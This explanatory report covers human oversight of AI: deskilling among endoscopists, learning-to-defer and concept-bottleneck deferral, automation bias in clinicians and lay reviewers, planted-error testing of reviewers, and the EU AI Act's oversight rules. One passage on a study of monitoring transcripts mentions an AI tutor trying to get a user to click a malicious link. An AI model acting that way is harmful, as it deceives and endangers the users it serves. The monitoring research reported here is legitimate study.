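The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the introduction of AI and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk called the result a surprise and suggested that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

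The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions the season, the mix of patients and longer-term trends. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the figure, but more of them were men, who have adenomas more often. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust fully for why patients had a colonoscopy, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

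The figures also don't show how many adenomas the endoscopists missed, since nobody knows how many patients had one. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy was nearly the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), and these carry the highest risk of cancer. If the endoscopists lost some skill, they may have missed mainly the less dangerous adenomas.

A prospective Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp they judged to be 5 mm or larger.

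| Endoscopists | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they used the tool was statistically significant. Their rate was also higher after the tool was removed, but that difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which endoscopist performed each colonoscopy.

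The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the tool is gone. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

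The trial can't rule out a moderate loss either, because the confidence interval for the experienced endoscopists extends to a drop from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies after the tool was removed. Endoscopists also estimated polyp sizes themselves, and the researchers did not use laboratory results to check which polyps were adenomas.

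Other studies suggest that endoscopists may keep or even gain skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, and endoscopists who already found many adenomas improved faster. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, but the endoscopists could also have improved for reasons unrelated to AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. Their study was retrospective and had only six endoscopists, so differences in individual ability could easily explain the result.

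## How a system can decide when to consult a fallible expert

A hospital can limit the harm from its experts' mistakes by asking them only about cases where they are likely to help and letting the model answer the rest. Handing a case, or a single concept within it, to an expert is called *deferral*. The share of cases or concepts the model answers itself is called *coverage*.

The expert doesn't review the cases that the model keeps, so the detection rate and the false override rate are both zero on those cases. This prevents the expert from overriding right answers but also from correcting wrong ones, so the benefit depends on which cases the system keeps.

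### When an expert is worth asking

*Learning to defer* is a family of methods for making this choice. Pugnana and colleagues describe a system with a model, an expert and a selector that decides whether the model or the expert answers each case. Developers train the model and the selector but treat the expert as fixed.

They judge the system by a *zero-one loss*, which counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Only the model's answer counts on a case the model keeps, and only the expert's on a case it defers. Developers can also add a cost *λ* for each consultation (unrelated to the *λ* in the joint training of CBMs). The expected loss on a case is then:

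- 1 − the model's chance of being right, if the model keeps the case
- 1 − the expert's chance of being right + *λ*, if the system defers it

The system should therefore defer when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than *λ*. A hospital that sets *λ* at 0.1 accepts up to ten consultations to avoid one error.

Both chances refer to the case at hand, or more exactly to all cases that look the same to the selector. An expert who is less accurate than the model overall can therefore still be worth asking. Suppose a model and a radiologist each read the same 1,000 head scans for bleeding, with these invented results:

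| Kind of scan | Number | Model right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 95% | 88% |
| With a metal implant | 100 | 60% | 85% |
| Blurred | 100 | 60% | 55% |

The model alone gets 880 scans right and the radiologist alone gets 844. If the system defers only the 100 scans with implants to the radiologist, it gets 905 right. Those consultations add 25 right answers, so they are worthwhile if *λ* is below 0.25.

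A simpler selector would defer whenever the model's confidence is low. It would also send the radiologist the blurred scans, because the model's confidence is just as low on those. The system would then get 900 scans right, five fewer, while consulting the radiologist twice as often. To avoid this, the selector needs data on how well the radiologist reads blurred scans.

### Training a model to defer

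No practical method minimises the zero-one loss directly, so developers use a *surrogate loss*, a function that is easier to minimise and whose best solution also minimises the zero-one loss. A common choice treats "defer" as an extra answer. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the network then gives probabilities for "disease", "no disease" and "defer" that add up to 100%. Each training case must include both the true answer and the expert's answer. The loss falls as the network puts more probability on the true answer and, if the expert was right, on "defer" too.

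With unlimited data, the best network gives each option a probability in proportion to how often it earns a reward. On the scans with implants, the model's preferred answer is right 60% of the time, the other answer 40% and the radiologist 85%. Dividing each figure by the sum of all three gives probabilities of 32%, 22% and 46%. "Defer" has the highest, so the system asks the radiologist. On the blurred scans, the two answers are right just as often as before but the radiologist is right only 55% of the time, so the system uses the model's preferred answer.

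To include the cost of asking, developers multiply the reward for deferring by 1 − *λ*. If the expert was wrong, they also add *λ* to the reward for every answer except "defer". The same calculation then favours deferral only if the expert's advantage exceeds *λ*.

### Deferring one concept at a time

Pugnana and colleagues apply this method to CBMs. In their *deferring concept bottleneck model* (DCBM), the label predictor and every concept detector each have their own "defer" option. A DCBM for skin lesions could detect dots itself, ask the dermatologist about streaks, and then either predict the diagnosis or leave that to the dermatologist too.

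This suits experts who are better at some concepts than others. In the robot experiment, only the knee detector (50% accurate) seemed to be worse than the simulated expert (80%), so a system that had learned this would consult the expert only about knees, provided *λ* was below 0.3.

Deferring the label helps when the list of concepts is incomplete, because an expert who sees the image can use features that the list leaves out.

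The training loss is the sum of the deferral losses for all the concepts and the label. Pugnana and colleagues prove that it is *consistent*, meaning that any model that minimises it also minimises the total number of mistakes plus *λ* for each deferral. The proof requires that the parts share no parameters, because otherwise minimising the sum might not minimise each part. Developers must therefore train the label predictor separately from the detectors, and the detectors can't share layers. Detectors in image models usually share layers, so the researchers first trained one network to process the images, froze it, and then trained a small separate detector for each concept on its output.

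The theorem describes the best possible solution, which training on limited data may not find. A test of this used synthetic data with 800 training cases and a simulated expert who was always right. With *λ* at 0, the ideal system would ask such an expert about every concept. With *λ* at 0.5, it would never ask about a yes-or-no concept, since even a guess is right half the time. Models trained with a surrogate called asymmetric softmax behaved almost exactly like this. Models trained with the surrogate described above answered about 26% of the concepts themselves when *λ* was 0 and asked the expert about roughly 17% when it was 0.5. A developer should therefore set *λ* by measuring the coverage it produces, rather than assume that a trained model will follow the theorem exactly.

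The loss also counts a wrong concept as heavily as a wrong label. Each detector defers if the expert is sufficiently more likely to be right, even if the answer could not change the diagnosis. The expert's answer still overwrites the detector's value, as in an ordinary CBM. *DeCoDe* (2025), another concept-based system, adds the option of combining the expert's answer with the model's, and reports better results than ordinary deferral even with unreliable annotations.

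### How much deferral improved accuracy

The table gives the main results on the synthetic data, again with an expert who is always right about both concepts and labels.

| *λ* | Label accuracy | Labels answered by the model | Concepts answered by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 98.0% | 65% | 24% |
| 0.15 | 95.0% | 83% | 36% |
| 0.20 | 88.6% | 95% | 48% |
| 0.50 | 83.0% | 100% | 100% |

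At a *λ* of 0.15, the model was 12 points more accurate than a CBM that never defers. It predicted 83% of the labels itself but deferred nearly two thirds of the concept values to the expert. Deferring only concepts gave an accuracy of 90.7% at the same *λ*, and deferring only labels gave 88.4%.

An infallible expert makes the selector's task easy, because the selector never has to learn where the expert fails. The other two tests used some answers from real people. One used photographs of ten kinds of object, described by 16 concepts that were not enough to tell a deer from a cat. Real annotators supplied the labels, and a simulated expert supplied perfect concepts. With *λ* at 0, the DCBM was 98.4% accurate while predicting 82% of the labels itself. An ordinary network that could defer the label was 94.7% accurate.

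On photographs of birds, the researchers reversed this, with perfect labels and fallible concepts. They generated the expert's concept answers at random from how certain the original annotators had said they were. Allowing the model to defer concepts brought no advantage over deferring only the label, and concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%. (The captions in the preprint of March 2025 swap the two kinds of expert, but its text makes the set-up clear. Pugnana and colleagues later published the work at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference; the figures here are the preprint's.)

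The bird result suggests that the annotators could add little to the information the detectors provided. In one photograph of a sparrow, the DCBM referred about five of the 112 concepts to the expert. Grass partly covered the bird's underparts, and its back was barely visible. The expert got some of these concepts wrong but fixed enough of the model's errors to correct the predicted species. In two other photographs, the expert was wrong about parts of the bird that were hidden.

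Under the ideal rule, asking quickly becomes less worthwhile as experts become less reliable. If *λ* is 0.1, an expert with an 80% chance of being right on every case is worth asking only when the model's chance of being right is below 70%. For an expert with a 60% chance, the limit is 50%, so the system should never ask about a yes-or-no concept, because the model's chance of being right is then at least 50%.

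### What the system must know about the expert

To learn where an expert is reliable, developers need that expert's past answers on many cases, given without seeing the model's output. If the radiologist in the example had read 100 scans with implants and got 85 right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy would run from about 77% to 91%. With 17 right out of 20, it would run from about 64% to 95%. At a *λ* of 0.1, the radiologist needs an accuracy above 70% to be worth asking, so those 20 scans would be too few to tell whether the system should defer. A DCBM needs such a record for every concept, including rare ones. Pooling a whole department's answers gives more data, but then the system learns about an average radiologist, who may differ from the one on duty.

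The method also assumes that the expert's accuracy stays the same. If the radiologist's accuracy on implants dropped from 85% to 55%, deferring those scans would lower the system's accuracy. Deployment may change the expert's accuracy, because an expert who receives only deferred cases sees a different mix from the training records. For example, radiologists seemed to call more mammograms suspicious when they read a set with unusually many cancers. The system also collects no new expert answers on the cases it keeps, so it can't detect whether the expert has become better at them.

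Finally, developers need a reference standard that doesn't depend on the expert. If a hospital uses its radiologists' reports as the true answers, the radiologists are right by definition, and a system that isn't penalized for consulting them should defer every case to them. If the answers come from a panel that shares some of the radiologists' mistakes, the system would still consult the radiologists too often.

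### When people know that the AI has deferred

Developers usually estimate the value of deferral by combining a model's answers with answers people gave on their own. This assumes that people answer a deferred case as they would have without any AI. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption by asking people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal.

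One system deferred images to people when the model's score fell within a certain range. The researchers chose the range that gave the best accuracy when tested on volunteers' past answers. Individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of images and the model on 97.2%. Choosing the right answer whenever either of them had it would have given 99.4% accuracy. The researchers settled on deferring 1% of images, which they estimated would cut human work from 302 hours a month to about three.

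They then showed 80 deferred images to 198 people recruited online, choosing images so that the model was right on half of them. For each image, participants saw no message, a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both the message and the prediction. Participants were right on 58.4% of images with no message and 61.9% when they knew only that the AI had deferred. The published averages imply about 59% when they saw both and 56% when they saw only the prediction.

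All these figures are far below the 96% that volunteers achieved on ordinary images, partly because the images that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Without seeing a prediction, people were right on about 66% of the images the model got right and about 50% of those it got wrong.

This overlap also explains why the predictions did harm. Before seeing the predictions, people already tended to agree with the model's right answers, so seeing those answers raised accuracy by only 5.1 points. They agreed less with its wrong answers, so seeing them could mislead more people, and it lowered accuracy by 8.7 points.

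Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message made people concentrate harder. But each participant saw some images with the message and some without, and nobody told them that the AI had deferred all 80 images. They may have assumed that images without the message were easy and looked at them less carefully, which would explain some of the 3.5-point difference. Two specialists who knew the dataset also did better with the message, which is encouraging, but two people are too few to show much.

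Clinicians responded less well in a later experiment. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none of them, and the clinicians decided which to treat. They worked on three cases without AI, then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either all of the AI's predictions or only those likely to help. The second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the other predictions.

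The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was usually wrong.

| | Clinician alone | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions present but left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Conditions absent but treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level, but clinicians still left more conditions untreated than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Clinicians may also have thought first of the conditions that had a visible prediction.

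This is harder to interpret because the cases without AI always came first, and the rate of untreated conditions rose by about the same amount in both groups. Fatigue, or anything else that made clinicians more likely to leave a condition untreated in the later cases, would produce the same pattern. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem, and it shows that withholding the predictions did not reduce undertreatment. The overall drop from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant.

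Clinicians who had used AI tools before recovered their full accuracy when the system withheld the predictions, while those without that experience recovered only a quarter of the accuracy they had lost. This may mean that people learn from experience how to interpret a deferral. But the experienced group had only 78 people, who were older and more often physicians than the others, and the experiment was not designed to compare the two groups.

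Even these results depend on a nearly ideal selector. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and only about one in ten of the withheld predictions was right. A real selector would not have the diagnoses, so it would show clinicians some wrong predictions and withhold more of the right ones.

The experiment is especially relevant to DCBMs, which also defer some items while showing values for others. If a dermatologist sees that the model has detected dots and is then asked about streaks, they may take the question as a hint that there are no streaks. This effect would not show up in answers recorded without the model.

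### Which cases to automate and what to show

Developers can measure how people respond to the AI instead of assuming that they ignore it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) did this for fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Online participants judged whether statements were true after seeing the AI's probability that each one was true. The researchers measured how often participants were right at each probability *x*, and they call this function *V*(*x*).

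If the AI's probabilities are well calibrated, *V* is enough to decide which cases to send to people. When the AI gives statements a 95% chance of being true, it is right about them 95% of the time. If people who see that figure are right only 88% of the time, the system should answer without them. If the AI gives 60% and people who see that figure are right 70% of the time, the system should ask them. The designer doesn't need to know whether people make mistakes from overconfidence, laziness or something else, because *V* already includes the effect.

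The shape of *V* also determines how much to tell people about the cases they receive. Suppose they are right 72% of the time when they see an AI probability of either 30% or 70%, but only 65% of the time when they see 50%. Replacing both figures with "about 50%" would lower their accuracy by seven percentage points. In the experiment, *V* had this kind of curve, so the best policy was to show people the AI's exact probability. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but not enough to make hiding the figure worthwhile.

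When the AI was confident, people who saw its probability were significantly less accurate than the AI alone. The best policy was therefore to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's probability.

The method assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way whatever the system does with the other cases. This could easily fail, for instance if people trusted the AI less once they knew that they received only the cases it had not decided itself. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024) tested this assumption in a second round, with a planned sample of 2,000 people. The paper used *V* to predict the accuracy of five policies, and each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

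When the AI decided some cases on its own, showing people its probability on the remaining cases did not detectably improve their accuracy. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the cases well between the AI and people. Without automation, showing the probability helped significantly, and a three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact figure.

Radiologists may be similar. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes an early version of the chest X-ray study with 227 radiologists, which concluded that the best system would usually assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. That conclusion applied only if radiologists kept combining the AI's evidence with their own badly. But the two groups seem to make mistakes for different reasons. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too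 little weight, whereas the fact-checkers responded to it about correctly but trusted their own judgement too much. Training people to trust the AI more would therefore address the radiologists' problem but not the fact-checkers'.

The best division also changes as models improve. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky later used the original participants' responses to estimate the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, without running a new experiment. The best policy would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI answer everything. However, the participants were lay people. A professional fact-checker with access to sources that the AI lacks would have a different *V* and might still be worth asking.

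## How to design, measure and regulate expert review

Even a system that defers well leaves some cases to the expert. A hospital can influence how accurately the expert handles them by changing when the expert sees the AI's answer, what else appears on the screen, how many people check a case and how much time they have. A change that makes reviewers more suspicious can raise both the detection rate and the false override rate, so a study of it needs to report both.

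### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Software can require physicians to record their own answer before it shows them the AI's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this to prevent *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Recording an answer first should mainly raise the detection rate, because a physician who has already found a bleed has a reason to question an AI that reports none.

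Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, a physician working alone is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, they disagree on 260. The AI is right in 180 of these and the physician in 80. In another 20 cases, both give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. A physician who always keeps their first answer scores 80%, and one who always defers to the AI scores 90%. If the physician records an answer before seeing the AI's, the disagreements show which cases need another look, but the physician can't benefit from them without further evidence about who is right.

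Having experts commit to an answer before they see the AI's doesn't always stop them from abandoning a right one. In a study by Pesapane and colleagues, breast radiologists made their own assessment before seeing a wrong recommendation, and they still moved away from a right answer in about a third of cases.

The main drawback is that the physician has to read every case in full, which takes time. But the hospital gets a record of unaided answers, which it needs to test what its experts know and to train a system to defer to them.

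Other *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that make people think before they accept an answer, take less time. The software can impose a delay, let the physician choose whether to see the AI's answer, or show a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that forcing functions can reduce overreliance. A hospital would still need to check how they affect false overrides before adopting them. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance, which gives vendors a reason to leave such features out.

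### A second reviewer

A second physician can settle the disagreements. Suppose this physician is also right 80% of the time, reads only the 260 disputed cases without seeing either answer, and has the deciding vote. They would side with the first physician in 64 of the 80 cases where the first physician is right, and in 36 of the 180 where the AI is right. Accuracy would rise to 92.8%. Compared with always using the first physician's answer, the false override rate would fall from 20% to 4% and the detection rate from 80% to 64%.

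This requires 260 extra readings per 1,000 cases, and it depends on the two physicians making different mistakes. If the second always agreed with the first, they would outvote the AI every time and accuracy would drop to 80%. If the second physician sees the first one's answer, or trained in the same department, accuracy may be closer to 80% than to 92.8%.

Two reviewers may also each rely on the other to be careful. Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system and found a risk that neither of its two official overseers would take responsibility.

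### Showing two answers or splitting up the question

Developers can change what the AI shows instead of changing the order of work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested two alternatives to a single recommendation. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing sources, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and logic puzzles. Some questions asked people to judge from a transcript whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. For the AI's answer to each question, the researchers took the most common answer from 20 attempts by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

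First, 420 people recruited online answered the questions without the study's AI assistance, and each question received three to five answers. Participants could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely entirely on those tools. The researchers dropped one source because the model got nearly all of its questions right, and held back 952 of the remaining questions for testing. The model was right on 68.9% of these and individual participants on 43.5%. Taking the majority answer for each question raised the human figure to 49.9%.

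Xu and colleagues then assigned each question to the model or to people, depending on how confident the model and the people were. The best rule answered 69.3% of the 952 questions correctly, about four more questions than the model alone. The study was far too small to confirm a gain of that size. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule could have added at most about nine percentage points to the model's score.

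Both forms of assistance covered only questions on which the model had low confidence. In one, 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the model broke each question into smaller ones, 59 people answered those it was unsure about, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. The table gives accuracy on the 122 low-confidence test questions, counting each person's answer separately.

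| Assistance | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Model's two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 29.0). When the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant (−2.2 to 12.7). Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, participants who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, because one of the two suggestions was sometimes correct. Those who rejected both were right 28.9% of the time.

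The contrast between the two gains is uncertain. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, they differ by 12 points, with an interval from about −2 to 26, so the two answers may have helped about as much in both situations. The questions the model got wrong were also much harder for people, who were less likely to recognise a right answer.

People with two answers changed 39.1% of the model's right answers to wrong ones and corrected 24.6% of its wrong answers. Their false override rate was just below the 40.6% break-even rate given by the formula for reviewed accuracy, so they were slightly more accurate than the model, at 38.3% against 37.7%, a difference of two answers out of 366. Such a high false override rate would greatly reduce a good model's accuracy, but this model was wrong on most of these questions.

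The smaller questions produced no such contrast between right and wrong model answers. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because participants worked without seeing the model's answers, but they also describe a screen that showed the model's proposed answers to the smaller questions. The assistance made no significant difference in either column, so it did not make people better at correcting the model.

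Results varied by type of question, though each group was small. On 20 fact-finding questions, the majority answer was right 55% of the time with smaller questions, 45% without assistance and 30% for the model alone. The method suited these questions because each fact could be looked up separately. On 16 questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% without assistance to 62.5% with smaller questions. This only matched the model's own accuracy, and the model had passed almost none of the smaller questions to people.

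The final answer was wrong for all 17 transcripts. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, but the model split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A radiologist who checks only the measurements in an AI's report could similarly miss a tumour that the AI never listed for measurement.

The participants were lay people, and experts would probably do better on the specialist questions. The study is therefore better evidence of how the form of assistance changes reliance than of how accurate physicians would be with either form.

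### Confidence scores

A confidence score could help reviewers detect more errors and make fewer false overrides by showing them which outputs to doubt. This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. This property, called *discrimination*, is different from calibration. Xu and colleagues' model was right on 76.8% of all the transcripts. If it had shown 77% confidence on every one, it would have been well calibrated, but the scores would not have helped reviewers choose which answers to check.

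The researchers measured discrimination with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. On 191 low-confidence questions of all types, the best method reached 0.81. On 306 transcripts, every method they tried was close to 0.50, no better than chance. Recalibrating the scores couldn't help, because it changes their size without showing which answers are wrong. A hospital should therefore check discrimination separately for each kind of case before showing scores to its physicians.

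Informative confidence scores helped the lay fact-checkers who had to judge every statement, and similar cues helped physicians in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial. The software costs little, but a display that helps with uncertain cases may make confident errors harder to catch, because the fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident.

### Workload and training

Tired or hurried reviewers may accept outputs they would otherwise question. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. These proposals are based on research into fatigue and attention, not trials of expert review, so we can't estimate from them how many more errors reviewers would catch in shorter sessions.

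A hospital that limits how many cases each physician reviews also has to make up for the errors in the cases left unread. A physician who catches half of the errors in 100 cases would have to catch every error in 50 randomly chosen ones to find as many. If the hospital can't hire more physicians, it therefore needs to leave out cases where the AI is rarely wrong, which is the purpose of deferral. If the physician was introducing more errors than they corrected, reading fewer cases would raise accuracy even if they became no more attentive.

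Training reviewers on a model's known errors could help them detect more errors with little effect on false overrides, because they would become more suspicious only where the model is weak. Suppose a model is right on 90% of scans overall, but on only 60% of the tenth that show a metal implant and so on 93.3% of the rest. A reviewer who knows only the overall figure should override when the evidence favours an error by more than 9 to 1. A reviewer who knows about the implants should use a threshold of 1.5 to 1 for those scans and 14 to 1 for the rest.

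People and models can make different kinds of errors. On fact-finding questions, Xu and colleagues found 12 that people got right and the model got wrong, each of which required looking up a single fact. The model was better than people at chaining several facts. In one set of transcripts, people recognised attempts at social manipulation that the model missed, while the model caught technical threats, such as suspicious links, that people had overlooked.

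General training seems less promising. Qazi and colleagues found that flawed advice still misled AI-trained physicians. Specific training also has a drawback. If a new version of the model fails on different cases, reviewers who have learned to look for the old errors could do worse than reviewers without that training. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular practice without AI, so that experts keep the skills they need to judge its output.

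### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can estimate its own detection rate by slipping wrong outputs with known answers into the normal workflow and counting how many its reviewers change. The number it needs follows from the usual formula for estimating a proportion:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

*p* is the expected rate, *m* is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a detection rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 planted errors. Measuring the false override rate requires many more outputs, all known to be correct.

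| Rate to estimate | Expected value | Margin of error | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 10 points | 96 planted errors |
| Detection | 50% | 5 points | 384 planted errors |
| False overrides | 5% | 2 points | 456 right outputs |
| False overrides | 5% | 0.6 points | about 5,070 right outputs |

The last row applies to the physician in the opening example, who overrode 5% of correct outputs when the break-even rate was 4.4%. A hospital would need about 5,000 correct outputs to tell those two figures apart. The break-even rate also depends on the detection rate, so if 96 planted errors show only that detection lies between 40% and 60%, the break-even rate could be anywhere from 3.6% to 5.3%. A hospital can therefore learn from about 100 planted errors that its physicians miss about half of the AI's errors, and still not know whether their review makes patients' results more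 or less accurate.

The formula treats each case as an independent test. If a physician reads 50 cases a day and one contains a planted error, reaching 96 planted errors takes 96 working days. Ten physicians could review that many in about ten days, but the result would be their average and could hide one who catches almost nothing. Comparing detection before and after a change in procedure is harder still, because even with 96 planted errors in each period, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points.

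Planting errors more often would be quicker, but reviewers who meet more errors may start to override the model more readily. The planted errors should also resemble the model's real ones. If software replaces a correct diagnosis with a random wrong one, a physician may spot the error easily. It is better to use past cases in which the model was wrong and pathology or follow-up later established the correct diagnosis. The software has to intercept every planted error before it affects a patient.

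Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations give reviewers who miss planted errors a break, a change of task or more training. They warn that the same data amount to workplace surveillance, and that managers could use them to judge staff. Reviewers who know this may concentrate on spotting planted errors, which would raise the measured detection rate without improving detection of real errors.

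Organisations can also track how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the AI. A falling review time may mean that reviewers are paying less attention or that they have become more efficient. These figures are useful for deciding when to run a proper test.

### Rereading accepted cases

Planted errors show only how reviewers handle the kinds of error an organisation thought to plant. To find kinds that nobody expected, the organisation can use *blind re-review*, in which a second expert assesses a random sample of accepted cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision.

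The second expert's own mistakes can inflate the measured error rate. In the opening example, the physician accepted 905 of the AI's 1,000 answers, of which 50 (5.5%) were wrong. Suppose the question has two possible answers and the second expert is right 95% of the time. If they reread all 905 cases, they would disagree with about 48 of the wrong answers and about 43 of the right ones. The hospital would see disagreement in 10% of cases, nearly twice the true error rate. It can correct for this if it knows the second expert's accuracy, or ask a panel to settle the disagreements.

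Rereading accepted cases reveals missed errors but not false overrides, so the hospital also needs to check the cases that the physician changed. The example has only 95 of these, so the hospital can reread them all. Together, the two checks give estimates of the detection, false override and repair rates for the model's real errors. The sample of accepted cases must be large, though, because if 5.5% are wrong, 200 cases contain only about 11 missed errors.

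Only independent outcomes, such as a cancer diagnosed after a mammogram was read as clear, reveal errors that the model and every reader share. These outcomes arrive too late to correct this month's procedures, but a hospital can use them to check whether its estimates from planted errors and rereadings were roughly right.

### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's rules on human oversight as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Developers, whom the Act calls providers, must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

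The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

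Article 14's duty on automation bias is only to enable awareness of it, which may not be enough. Vicente and Matute's participants often adopted the AI's errors even though most had noticed that it made mistakes. Article 14 also sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false override rate, and prescribes no test of reviewers. A provider could therefore supply clear warnings and a working override button to a hospital whose physicians miss most of the system's errors.

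The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example from their faces. A deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person independently rejects half of the false matches, the pair stops 75% of them. If each also wrongly rejects 5% of the true matches, the pair rejects 9.75% of them. Separate checks matter because a second person who defers to the first adds nothing. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

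None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems classed as high-risk under Article 6(1) and Annex I, which cover products subject to EU product legislation.

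The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says in its recitals that delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The recitals also describe a softer duty on *AI literacy*, the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, whereas they previously had to ensure a sufficient level of it. This gives employers more freedom over how they train reviewers, though Article 14 will still require that overseers can understand a high-risk system's limitations.

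It is not yet clear how regulators will check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists, but showing whether reviewers press it in the right cases requires an experiment or a measurement like those above.

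### Whether oversight rules protect people

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination by AI. They had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

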